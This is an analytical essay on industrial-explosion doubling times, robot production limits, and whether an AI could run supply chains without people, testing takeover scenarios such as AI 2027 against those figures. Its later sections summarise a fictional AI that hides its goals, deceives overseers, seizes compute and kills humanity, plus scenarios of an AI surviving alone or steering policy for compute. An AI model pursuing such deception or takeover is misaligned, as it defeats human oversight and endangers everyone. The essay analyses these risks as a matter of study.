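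A supply chain can be almost fully automated and still stop without people. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because one elbow motor has worn out. Suppose a million robots, each with two elbow motors, run all the mines, fabs and power plants. The robots can make all their own parts except those motors, which come from a factory that still depends on people. The motors last a year on average, so the robots need 2 million replacements a year.

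If the people disappeared, a stock of 500,000 spare motors would last three months. After that, with a constant failure rate and no new motors, the number still working would fall to 37% within a year and 14% within two. The AI could reuse good motors from broken robots, but it would soon run out of elbows while it still had plenty of legs and cameras. With fewer robots to maintain them, the power plants and fabs would start to fail too. Output would eventually fall to zero even though machines had been doing well over 99% of the work, so by Cotra's measure AI production would not have reached adequacy.

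The AI would try to find a substitute before its spares ran out. It would succeed if

stock of the part ÷ yearly use > years needed to develop a replacement

A robot's elbow motors are fairly simple, and a capable AI with hundreds of thousands of working robots could probably build a cruder version in time. The mirrors in an EUV machine would be much harder to make, and only Zeiss makes them. Tin from the light source slowly coats the nearest mirror, so fabs have to replace it regularly. Without new mirrors, the AI might have to use older lithography, which makes less efficient chips.

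Every essential part without a ready substitute adds another way to fail. If a supply chain has 1,000 essential steps and an AI has a 99.9% chance of managing each one, its chance of managing all of them is 0.999^1000, or 37%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. These figures treat the steps as independent, which is probably too pessimistic, because an AI that had mastered 990 of them might well work out the other ten if its stocks lasted long enough.

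## How fast could robots and factories multiply?

An AI with machines that could do every job would start with very few of them and would have to use them to make more. People usually express the speed of such growth as a *doubling time*, the time it takes a quantity, such as the number of robots, to double. In ten years, 1,000 robots would become about a million with a doubling time of one year, but only 4,000 with a doubling time of five years.

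Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought use the term *industrial explosion* for accelerating growth in physical production once machines can make more machines. Published estimates put its early pace at about one doubling a year. Most of these estimates are for an economy that already has the right mix of factories, which today's economy lacks.

### A small model of growth

Suppose a group of factories is worth *K* dollars and can make *Y* dollars' worth of new factories and machines in a year. If the owner only stored what the factories made, the total would double after *K*/*Y* years. But new machines can go to work as well, and if they do so at once, growth compounds:

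doubling time = ln 2 × *K*/*Y*, or about 0.69 × *K*/*Y*

Davidson and Hadshar use this kind of ratio for their first estimate. In 2022, American manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and produced $2.6 trillion of value added, which is their sales minus the materials and services they bought. (The paper prints billions, but the figures are trillions.) Dividing the first figure by the second gives 2.1 years, which the paper rounds to two.

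The two-year estimate ignores compounding. With compounding, the same figures give a doubling time of 1.4 years, or 1.8 if new machines only start work at the end of each year. Wear lengthens the doubling time. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, growth falls from 48% to 38% a year and the 1.4 years becomes 1.8. The two corrections mostly cancel, so two years is a fair reading of the data.

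Davidson and Hadshar get from two years to one by assuming that AI managers would get two to four times as much out of the same factories. They also expect savings from running day and night to outweigh the cost of labor, which the ratio leaves out. So the final figure of a year or less depends as much on a guess about AI management as on manufacturing data. The ratio covers only manufacturers, which buy ore, electricity and transport from industries with their own mines, power plants and railways. An economy without people would have to multiply those too.

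### A robot's payback time

The second estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back the cost of making it. An American manual laborer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would work three times the hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that an AI would make it twice as productive as an average worker. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of around $100,000, the robot would pay for itself in five months.

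Davidson and Hadshar consider a doubling time of five months too short. A robot's price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each new factory would have to pay for itself in about one year, making that part of the robot's cost ten times as high. Builders would also have to put up factories in weeks instead of the usual one or two years. These problems shrink at a doubling time of about two years, so they raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year or less, because cheap AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost today.

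How quickly a robot pays for itself is a poor guide to how fast a whole economy can grow. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour. The robot pays for itself in six weeks, but Binder calculates that the economy would take about a year to double. Robots are a small part of what has to grow, and an owner who has earned enough to buy a second robot still depends on others to make the steel and motors and build the factory.

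Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this second method. Their paper is also inconsistent about the result, which is about a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of one appendix. Either would be fast by past standards. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars took about two years when demand was high.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper to make. They estimate from the history of costs in other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would take a year and a half in total, and the three after that nine months. In theory, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into six years. Davidson and Hadshar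 look to biology for a limit on this pace, noting that fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. But the first three doublings take half of the six years, so what an AI could build within a few years depends heavily on the starting pace.

### Binder's input-output calculation

Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, includes the mines and power plants that the manufacturing ratio leaves out. He assumes the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, and argues that it could also run robots. He otherwise assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017. He uses the US government's input-output tables for that year, which cover 402 industries. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, explains the method and uses 398 of those industries.

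If people consume nothing, each industry's output has three uses. Other industries use it up, it replaces worn-out equipment, or it becomes new equipment. When every industry grows at the same rate *g*, this means

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* is the list of yearly outputs. For each dollar of output, *A* gives the inputs used up, *D* the equipment that needs replacing and *B* the equipment in place. A computer searches for the highest *g* at which no industry runs short of anything.

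With a single industry, the equation becomes *g* = (1 − *a* − *d*)/*b*. Suppose each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of inputs and 10 cents of replacement equipment, and requires 70 cents' worth of equipment in place. Then *g* is 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, and the economy doubles in 1.2 years (0.69/0.57).

The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

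| Condition added | Equipment used as much as in 2017 | Equipment used around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers replace labor at a cost | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Equipment takes a month to start work, buildings six months | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

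The last row uses a standard economic model of saving, and its result depends heavily on how much people choose to consume. In a simpler case from Binder's article, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder argues that this is largely because extra factories would have no workers, and that once robots could staff them, competition between countries and companies would push the share consumed down.

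Energy could slow growth further. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown several times over. He estimates that if solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants replaced fossil fuels, the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

Construction delays do more harm the faster an economy grows. If new equipment starts work *τ* years after the economy commits the materials, the growth rate in a one-industry economy becomes

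*g* = (*Y*/*K*) × e^(−*gτ*)

The next table applies this formula to the American manufacturing figures, and to factories that are twice as productive.

| Average delay | Factories as in 2022 | Factories twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 years | 0.7 years |
| 1 year | 2.0 years | 1.3 years |
| 2 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

Doubling the factories' productivity halves the doubling time if there is no delay, but cuts it by only a third if there is a two-year delay. Binder points out that builders don't need all the materials on the first day, so the average delay is about half the construction time. A two-year project therefore belongs in the one-year row.

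*The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that changing production methods could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months. Factories without people need no offices, and buildings that will soon be a tiny part of the economy don't have to last 30 years. With cheap robot labor, returning to older methods could make economic sense. A 1947 steel mill, for example, employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per ton of steel. The gains from less durable equipment are the least certain, because they rest on Claude's estimates, not measurements, of how far engineers could simplify each type.

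### Starting from today's economy

All these doubling times are for an economy that has already specialized in growth. Construction would make up almost 20% of its output, up from 5% today, and machinery 17%, up from 1%. American industry can't switch immediately, because it makes too few of the machines that make other machines.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the change would take. Its simplest version imagines a new sector run entirely by robots, into which investors put a fixed share of the existing economy's output each year. The new sector also reinvests everything it makes. Total output has doubled when the new sector is as large as the old economy, which takes

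*t* = ln(1 + *gv*/*s*)/*g* years

where *g* is the new sector's own growth rate, *v* is the capital needed per dollar of yearly output and *s* is the share that investors put in. With *g* at 0.6 and *v* at 3, it takes 4.5 years if *s* is 13%, roughly what the United States now invests in physical capital. If *s* is only 0.1%, it takes 12.5 years. Binder's own answers are about five and about twelve. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 adds only eight years, since most of the growth comes from the new sector itself.

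Binder's fuller model divides the economy into 71 sectors and keeps consumption at today's level or higher. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity is the slowest of the important sectors because it is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. If all equipment runs around the clock and new plants work as soon as investors pay for them, electricity output doubles in 2.4 years. With half-year construction delays and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. In the article, Binder gives about four years for the first doubling of electricity and "several years" for production as a whole.

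Even these figures generously assume that the robots work well and investors are ready from the first day. *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that an initial period of hesitation and learning could add time. But companies may already have moved much of the economy towards automation by the time such robots exist, which would save some time.

An AI that needed only one gigawatt would not have to wait for the whole economy to double. A gigawatt is about 1% of the Texas grid's record demand. Building the Abilene campus took roughly 10,000 worker-years, and Binder counts a robot that works around the clock as four workers. If robots were as good as people, 2,500 of them could do that work in a year, which is fewer than a sixth of the humanoids made in 2025. For construction alone, what robots lack is skill. Large numbers become necessary when robots also have to replace the people in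 mines, fabs and power plants.

### How many robots could factories make?

In an April 2026 study of how quickly robot manufacturers could expand, Epoch AI estimates that they made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base. Epoch AI considers four-legged robots a better guide. Manufacturers made about 81,000 of them, with output doubling every ten months, and customers already use them for inspection and security. Output of robotic arms, the most mature type, was 570,000 a year and took about eight years to double.

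If demand for robots surged, the first limit would be the time it takes to build factories. A car plant is a reasonable comparison, and Tesla's in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Epoch AI thinks six to nine months is realistic in China if cost doesn't matter. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more, though converting an existing car plant may take only six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, as much as 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

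Parts are the other limit, particularly *reducers*, the precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A basic humanoid uses six planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry uses any. Each humanoid also needs four reducers of a second kind, used in elbows, and annual production of 2 million is again enough for 500,000 robots. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers in total.

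Reducers are much easier to make than chips because their tolerances are in micrometers instead of nanometers and the factories don't need cleanrooms. Based on existing expansion plans, Epoch AI expects output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. A surge in demand might increase it 10 to 30 times.

Epoch AI then imagines that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand jumps at the end of 2027, when humanoid production has reached about 200,000 a year. It judges a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year "clearly achievable" by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, while anything above 15 million would require unusually good luck. Even the lower range means that production doubles every 9 to 12 months, close to Forethought's figure. But robot makers can grow that fast because they are small customers of very large industries, so their growth is weak evidence of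 how fast steel or electricity production could double.

The study assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and it leaves out robots building robots. Epoch AI expects robot labor to shorten the timetable after the first few waves of production. In the early years it might not help much, because labor is a minor constraint. Factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need at most 120,000 staff, plus 40,000 people to build them. If each robot replaced four workers, 40,000 robots, or 0.4% of one year's output, could do all of that work. To speed up the expansion, robots would also have to work for the suppliers, making gearboxes and the machines that cut them.

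*The AI Industrial Explosion* cites Epoch AI's higher numbers to support its own forecast, which passes 20 million robots around the fourth year. The lower range supports it less well. If production grew smoothly from 200,000 a year to between 1.5 and 3 million over three years and kept growing at the same rate for a fourth, factories would have made 4 to 8 million robots in total. Whether that is enough to do without people depends on how many workers the robots have to replace. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems. If robots could do all the jobs and each replaced four workers, 5 million robots could replace 20 million people. Both forecasts could reach 5 million robots within about five years of the surge in demand.

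### What wartime production shows

Epoch AI also looks at how quickly production rose in past emergencies. The table gives the factor by which yearly output grew before and after each shock, and the doubling time that the post-shock factor implies.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 8 months |
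| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0× | 1.7× | 16 months |

In the cases Epoch AI considers most comparable, the growth factor rose by 1.4 to 2.2 times. It rose more than that for synthetic rubber and less for drones. Even with rubber, the American government needed four years to build the industry from almost nothing. Applied to humanoids, the 1.4 to 2.2 range would mean 10 to 30 million robots a year by the end of 2030, more than Epoch AI expects once it accounts for factories and gearboxes.

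Demand for a robot that could replace a manual worker might be greater than for any of these products. But wartime governments could order companies to change what they made, which investors can't do. The American figures also depended on existing factories, since car plants switched to making military vehicles. Wartime mobilization is therefore good evidence that an economy can redirect its factories within a year or two, but much weaker evidence that its whole stock of factories, mines and power plants could double every year, which wartime production didn't require.

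### Can robots do all the work?

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the economic theory and conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even if nobody automated research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain that this hasn't happened yet because machines have so far needed people to work alongside them, so adding more machines eventually stops helping. The growth estimates are based on the assumption that machines no longer need people. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

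Binder argues for the assumption. Remote-controlled arms have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots, so machines can do skilled work when something intelligent controls them. People with a simple two-fingered hook in place of a hand have farmed and welded. He thinks an AI able to do every remote job would have the spatial reasoning and real-time control to run such machines.

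This is good evidence that crude hands can do a lot. It is weaker evidence that they could do all the work in a supply chain, because people have mainly used remote control where they couldn't go themselves, and other people repaired the equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the general dexterity of today's robots to that of an extremely drunk person, though they add that robots are improving rapidly. They see control and cost as the main barriers.

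If the robots and the computing that replaces workers both cost ten times Binder's central estimate, the doubling time at 2017 levels of equipment use rises only from 1.2 years to 2.1. Durability could matter more than cost. A $30,000 robot must last at least six weeks to pay for itself. At the same hourly rate, the million-dollar prototype that Lee describes would have to last almost four years, but he imagines it needing repair after a few days.

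### Fabs hidden in an average

The input-output calculation relies on a rough average for chips. The government publishes equipment stocks for only about 70 broad industry groups, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* assigns each detailed industry its group's average. It therefore treats a leading-edge fab full of €240 million lithography machines as needing the same capital per dollar of output as electronics manufacturing in general.

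In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader objected that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck. According to the reply, chips are a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and a larger industry can make up for long lead times by starting more orders. The reply came with two caveats, that Binder had not looked into this in detail and that a larger sector could be hiding the problem. Another reader suggested that EUV lithography might be hard to expand quickly, while production of chips made with older processes would be much easier to expand.

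A part can be essential even if it accounts for a small share of cost, as with the elbow motors. How soon chips would run short depends on how much computing a robot worker needs. Binder assumes in his central case that one server with eight accelerators can replace about 130 workers. At that rate, the 40 million H100-equivalents probably running at the end of 2026 could supply enough computing for 650 million workers, and chips would not limit the number of robots for years. But his figure relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power that spans four orders of magnitude. If each worker needed a hundred times as much computing, the same chips would be enough for only 6.5 million.

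An AI seeking frontier-scale compute needs chips, so an economy that doubled its steel and machinery but not its fabs wouldn't be enough. The world's AI computing capacity has recently been growing 2.6-fold a year, doubling about every nine months, which is already faster than most of Binder's results. Once accelerators take most of the wafers that existing fabs make, though, growth will depend much more on new fabs. If the output of EUV machines doubled every year from 65 in 2026, it would reach 130 in 2027 and 260 in 2028, whereas ASML's plans come to about 85 and 110.

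The delays in the model are also shorter than the ones buyers face. *The AI Industrial Explosion* counts three months for a power transformer, the time a factory takes to make one, and leaves out the years a customer may spend in the queue. This is reasonable once an economy has built enough transformer factories, but in the first few years buyers would still have to wait. The series also assumes that AGI would shorten the processing of an advanced wafer from 90 days to about 30. The Samsung engineer's much lower estimate of what AI could do for fabs rests partly on such steps being hard to shorten.

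### One task in twenty

Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labor, because the workers whose other tasks were automated could all move to that one. He expects that someone will have automated that last task by then.

The arithmetic is right if all tasks take equal amounts of labor and any worker can do any of them. If people still do a share *h* of the work, production can grow by a factor of 1/*h*, so if they still do one task in five, it can grow only fivefold.

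A lack of skills could reduce this growth much further. If the remaining task is installing lithography machines or wiring switchgear, most displaced workers couldn't start doing it right away. Suppose only a tenth of them could learn it in time. The workforce for that task would then grow from 5% of all workers to 14.5%, and production could grow by a factor of 2.9 instead of 20. AI coaching might let many more people learn, at least for construction work. Even twentyfold growth is only 4.3 doublings, so at one doubling a year, companies would have a little over four years to automate the last task before labor became scarce again.

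Binder describes an economy in which displaced people are available and willing to work, so his answer doesn't apply to an AI that has to manage without them.

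## Timescales in fast and slow takeover scenarios

Takeover scenarios have to explain which people help the AI, how long it needs them, and why they don't stop it, all of which Binder's calculations leave out. In *fast takeover scenarios*, an AI gains decisive power within months to a few years of matching human experts, while in *slow* ones this takes many years or decades. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known fast scenario. It begins with unreliable AI assistants in 2025 and ends with the death of nearly everyone in 2030. Even this scenario doesn't depend on fast factories at the start.

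### Limits on AI progress and limits on automation

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, separates limits on AI progress from limits on automation. A shortage of computing power slows the improvement of AI itself, while construction times and regulations slow AI's effect on the rest of the economy. If both limits are tight, AI gets a little better, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the new chips to get better again. Each round has to wait for construction, so the whole process takes decades.

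Alexander and his co-authors dispute the limits on AI progress, because better software gets more out of the same chips. He attributes about half of AI's improvement since 2020 to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power. As a rough formula, with today's speeds set to 1:

speed of AI progress = ½ × speed of algorithmic progress + ½ × speed of compute growth

If AI researchers made algorithms improve ten times as fast while the supply of chips did not grow, AI as a whole would improve five times as fast as it does now.

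Sceptics reply that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so algorithms can't improve that fast with a fixed supply of them. Alexander accepts part of this, but when he and his co-authors asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants and no extra compute, most answered "somewhat faster". He expects such gains to compound and bring AI to superintelligence in about a year.

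People are poor judges of this kind of speedup. In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo describes a METR experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but thought they were working faster. METR's later finding that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is better evidence because it doesn't depend on researchers' impressions. If compute grew at its usual pace, the formula implies that algorithms would have to improve 2.8 times as fast to produce that speedup, which is a large effect but far less than tenfold.

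If software alone can take AI to superintelligence, the lead times for chips, power and buildings don't prevent it, because the developer already has frontier-scale compute. In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has 2.5 million H100-equivalents and 2 gigawatts of power in late 2025. OpenAI actually had about 1.7 million and 1.9 gigawatts. Lead times start to matter when the AI tries to change something outside the data center.

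### Whom the AI relies on in *AI 2027*

The story splits into two branches in late 2027. In the branch that ends in takeover, OpenBrain has a superintelligent system, Agent-5, by November 2027 and runs 400,000 copies of it. Agent-5 secretly has its own goals, but it doesn't try to escape. Kokotajlo and colleagues think people would eventually notice an escape, and that the AI would probably lose more than it gained.

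At this stage the AI relies on OpenBrain's staff, the committee that oversees them and everyone who keeps the data centers running. It wins their trust by doing excellent work and hiding anything that would alarm them. By December it also advises senior officials. It could perhaps seize power openly, but it waits because people could still switch it off, and they still have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical capabilities.

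By mid-2028 Agent-5 secretly has almost complete control of OpenBrain's compute, which amounted to about a fifth of the world's in late 2027. OpenBrain's managers believe they are still in charge, so people keep running the data centers.

The physical expansion begins only then, and people do the work. The American and Chinese militaries each want new weapons because their AIs have persuaded them that the other side is building them. Both governments set up special economic zones, where they waive regulations and let the AI plan construction. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay, and Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones are producing a million robots a month.

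At first the zones depend on human mines and on parts and materials from the ordinary economy. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a zone economy would take about a year to double without this trade, and less with it. By late 2029 only a few human industries still have anything to sell to the robot economy. In early 2030 the robot economy fills the zones and large parts of the ocean, and in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

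In this scenario, the AI needs people for about two years after it becomes superintelligent and doesn't attack until it can do without them, which is consistent with the sceptics' view.

### A million robots a month

The two-year timeline depends on robot production growing extremely fast. A million robots a month is 12 million a year. In Epoch AI's study of a surge in demand at the end of 2027, factories start from about 200,000 humanoids a year. Production of 5 to 10 million a year is plausible only by the end of 2030. Going from 200,000 to 12 million in one year takes almost six doublings, or one every two months. Even synthetic rubber production, the fastest-growing of Epoch AI's wartime examples, took five months to double.

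This comparison is somewhat unfair because the zones make many kinds of robots. In 2025, manufacturers produced about 670,000 humanoids, four-legged robots and robotic arms in total. Reaching 12 million from there takes just over four doublings. If output didn't grow before 2028, it would still have to double every three months.

Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the AI to start by converting existing factories, about five times as fast as countries did in the Second World War. Alexander's example from that war is Willow Run, the bomber plant that Ford built for the American government. Three years after the government's request, the plant was finishing a bomber every hour. Alexander thinks a superintelligence would get the money, political support and factories it needed, and points out that in 2025 OpenAI was worth more than all American car companies combined, excluding Tesla. But he is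 sceptical that a superintelligence could do in one year what took three in the 1940s.

The assumption is reasonable for a single plant. A fifth of three years is about seven months, and Epoch AI thinks people could convert a car plant in six to ten months without a superintelligence. Tesla's Shanghai factory can make about 750,000 vehicles a year. If a robot took as much assembly work as a car, 16 factories of that size could make 12 million robots a year.

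Parts would be harder to get. If all 12 million robots were basic humanoids, they would need 72 million planetary gearboxes a year, 24 times current production. Epoch AI thinks a surge in demand could raise production 10 to 30 times by 2030, but the scenario needs the increase two years earlier. A superintelligence might design robots that use fewer or simpler gearboxes, but someone would still have to test the new design and make the tools for it within the same year.

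Kokotajlo and colleagues argue for a doubling time of about a year by comparing a car factory's weight with the weight of the cars it makes in a year. They estimate that the Shanghai plant weighs well under a million tons and can produce 1.5 million tons of cars a year. But the plant buys steel, glass and many parts from other companies, and a ton of the machine tools a factory needs takes far more work to make than a ton of car. Input-output calculations are better evidence because they include the suppliers.

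The scenario's ending is at least consistent with its own figures. If robot production doubles every year from the start of 2029, the zones will make about 32 million more robots by mid-2030. If each robot replaces four workers, they can do the work of almost 130 million people, which is more than Cotra thinks the world's AI systems now need. At Epoch AI's rates, the AI would depend on people for several years longer.

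### A transfer of existing compute

In the other branch, OpenBrain's overseers vote to slow down, and researchers then catch the AI lying to them. The company replaces it with a weaker system whose reasoning people can read. This system speeds up AI research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for the one it replaces, and China begins to catch up.

The president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to protect the lead. He shuts down the AI projects of five competitors and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. The United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute, but the 20% outside OpenBrain is in small clusters, runs critical services or is too hard to secure.

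In the accompanying forecast, the world has about 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, so the order moves about 30 million to OpenBrain without anyone having to build more. That is nearly twice as many as were probably running worldwide two years earlier.

People keep control of the AI in this branch, so the transfer isn't a takeover. But an AI that had the president's trust could recommend the same order for its own reasons, and it would gain far more compute this way than by building data centers. It would need the rival companies to cooperate. In the story, their leaders accept token payments and join the new project, but Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if they resisted, the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare".

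### How the forecasts have changed

*AI 2027* shows roughly the course its authors considered most likely, but their median dates for AGI were somewhat later, as they explain in a footnote. By September 2025, when Rodriguez interviewed him, Kokotajlo's own median was 2029. He also gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI progress would stall for a long time.

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, then published a new forecasting model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Three months later the group moved its dates earlier again, and Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for an AI that could automate coding, which had been late 2029. In a more recent update, the group expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

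These revisions concern software. They change when the physical expansion could begin, but they don't make it easier to reach a million robots a month within 13 months of superintelligence. An earlier start makes that target harder to reach, because fewer robot and gearbox factories will exist when the expansion begins.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and the plan doesn't try to stop economic growth.

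*A short summary of AI 2040* quotes the group's forecast that, without a deal, only two months would separate AI that outperforms top human experts from superintelligence. An advanced wafer takes about three months to process, so a chip started on the first day would still be unfinished when the two months ended. Software would therefore have to provide nearly all of the improvement.

If the two countries make a deal, they can use the supply chain that sceptics describe to control AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that inspectors from both countries can follow every new chip because so few firms design and make them. Under the plan, the governments also use sales records to find existing chips and move them to data centers that both sides can inspect.

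The group expects them to find 98.5% of the chips. The missing 1.5% of the 40 million H100-equivalents running in late 2026 would be 600,000, about as many as SpaceXAI used a year earlier. That was frontier-scale compute at the time, but it would soon fall behind the frontier. The group calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the compute would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion.

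Companies train more capable AI from the early 2030s and pause mid-decade, when it matches the best human minds. Both countries keep AI-driven industry in monitored special economic zones. Even so, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. According to a footnote that one reader quotes, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, despite strict limits on robot production.

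Growing 200-fold takes 7.6 doublings, one every 16 months on average. That pace is close to Binder's results for an economy that already has the right mix of factories. But he expects the first doubling to be much slower, about four years for electricity. If the first doubling of the whole economy also took four years, the rest would have to take 11 months each.

Computing grows even faster in the plan. The American government pays every citizen a dividend tied to compute production, which rises 64-fold in two years, from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. If compute production alone caused this increase, production would have to double every four months, while the world's AI computing capacity now takes about nine months to double. Other factors, such as falling prices, may also raise the dividend, but most of the increase would probably require new fabs, which take years to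 reach full production. The short summary is otherwise very favorable, but it includes the criticism that the plan doesn't explain its robotics forecasts in more detail.

People and governments supply everything in Plan A, and inspectors monitor them. Plan A therefore shows what the group thinks industry could achieve with full cooperation, but it gives very little evidence about an AI that acts against its owners' wishes.

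### One chip, a solar panel and a robot

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI could manage without industry from the start. He argues that if everyone died and the power grid failed, an AI could rebuild from one chip with its own solar panel and one remote-controlled robot. The robot would collect more chips and panels from houses and data centers, and each chip would run another copy of the AI. The copies would build more robots from scavenged parts.

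Byrnes says that solar panels last about 30 years and that well-kept chips can last for decades. Robots that students built for $20,000 can already vacuum and cook a meal. Making new chips would take much longer, but nobody would be left to interfere. The AI could also choose simpler methods, such as filling enormous warehouses with electron-beam lithography machines. These draw patterns with a beam of electrons and are far too slow for today's chip industry, but they are much easier to build than EUV machines.

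A critic replied that chips and robots depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. The critic added that the grid would probably collapse within days. Byrnes pointed out that the AI in his scenario didn't use the grid, and the critic then agreed that it could rebuild its supply chains, though slowly and with difficulty.

The critic was right to concede the point about electricity, because a chip with a solar panel and some car batteries has far fewer parts that can break than a captured data center, which might well fail within months. The claim about how much one chip can do is more doubtful. A model with 10 trillion parameters needs about 125 H100s, which draw 87.5 kilowatts. If a 400-watt panel averages 80 watts over day and night, powering them takes about 1,100 panels, plus batteries. Byrnes expects future AI to run on far less hardware, perhaps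 one chip for each human equivalent, but data on how long factories take to build can't settle whether he is right.

The scenario also requires the first robot to repair itself or build a second one before it breaks. If it built a second and the number of robots then doubled every year, there would be a million in 19 years. The AI would still be a long way from frontier-scale compute. A gigawatt of power would take 12.5 million solar panels producing 80 watts each.

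But such an AI could survive. If Byrnes is right, an AI could attack without waiting for a robot economy, which would greatly weaken Cotra's point that it would destroy itself by attacking too early.

### Slow takeoff and normal technology

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over a full four years before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, so even in a slow takeoff the economy would grow far faster than it does today, when doubling takes about 20 years.

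Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy, companies will already be using one that is slightly worse. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* asks whether human-level AI will be "a bolt from the blue" or follow years of nearly as capable systems.

*AI 2027* describes a fast takeoff by this test, because the economy still looks fairly ordinary a year or so before the robot zones begin to double. Plan A could be fast or slow, since holding back AI doesn't necessarily make industrial growth slow. If the world economy grew by 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% in the four years before its first one-year doubling, it would be 94% larger, just short of the doubling that slow takeoff requires.

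Slow takeoff gives people more time to notice that something is wrong, but it also weakens the skeptical argument, because most of the lead times would pass before a dangerous AI existed. Four years is enough to build a fab or, on a favorable schedule, to connect a large data center in Texas. Weaker AI would already have made such projects profitable. A dangerous AI that arrived at the end of this period would find far more chips, power stations and robots than exist now, and more of them would run without people.

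Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and argue that its large economic effects will take decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and organisations adopting those products. Electric power did little for factory productivity for nearly 40 years because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

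The growth of AI hardware looks less normal, since the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. But Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with how quickly people change the way they work, and a company can buy a million chips much faster than a hospital or a mine can reorganise itself around AI. The long waits for grid connections and the political reaction to data centers in Texas also fit their account better than the scenario in which governments waive regulations.

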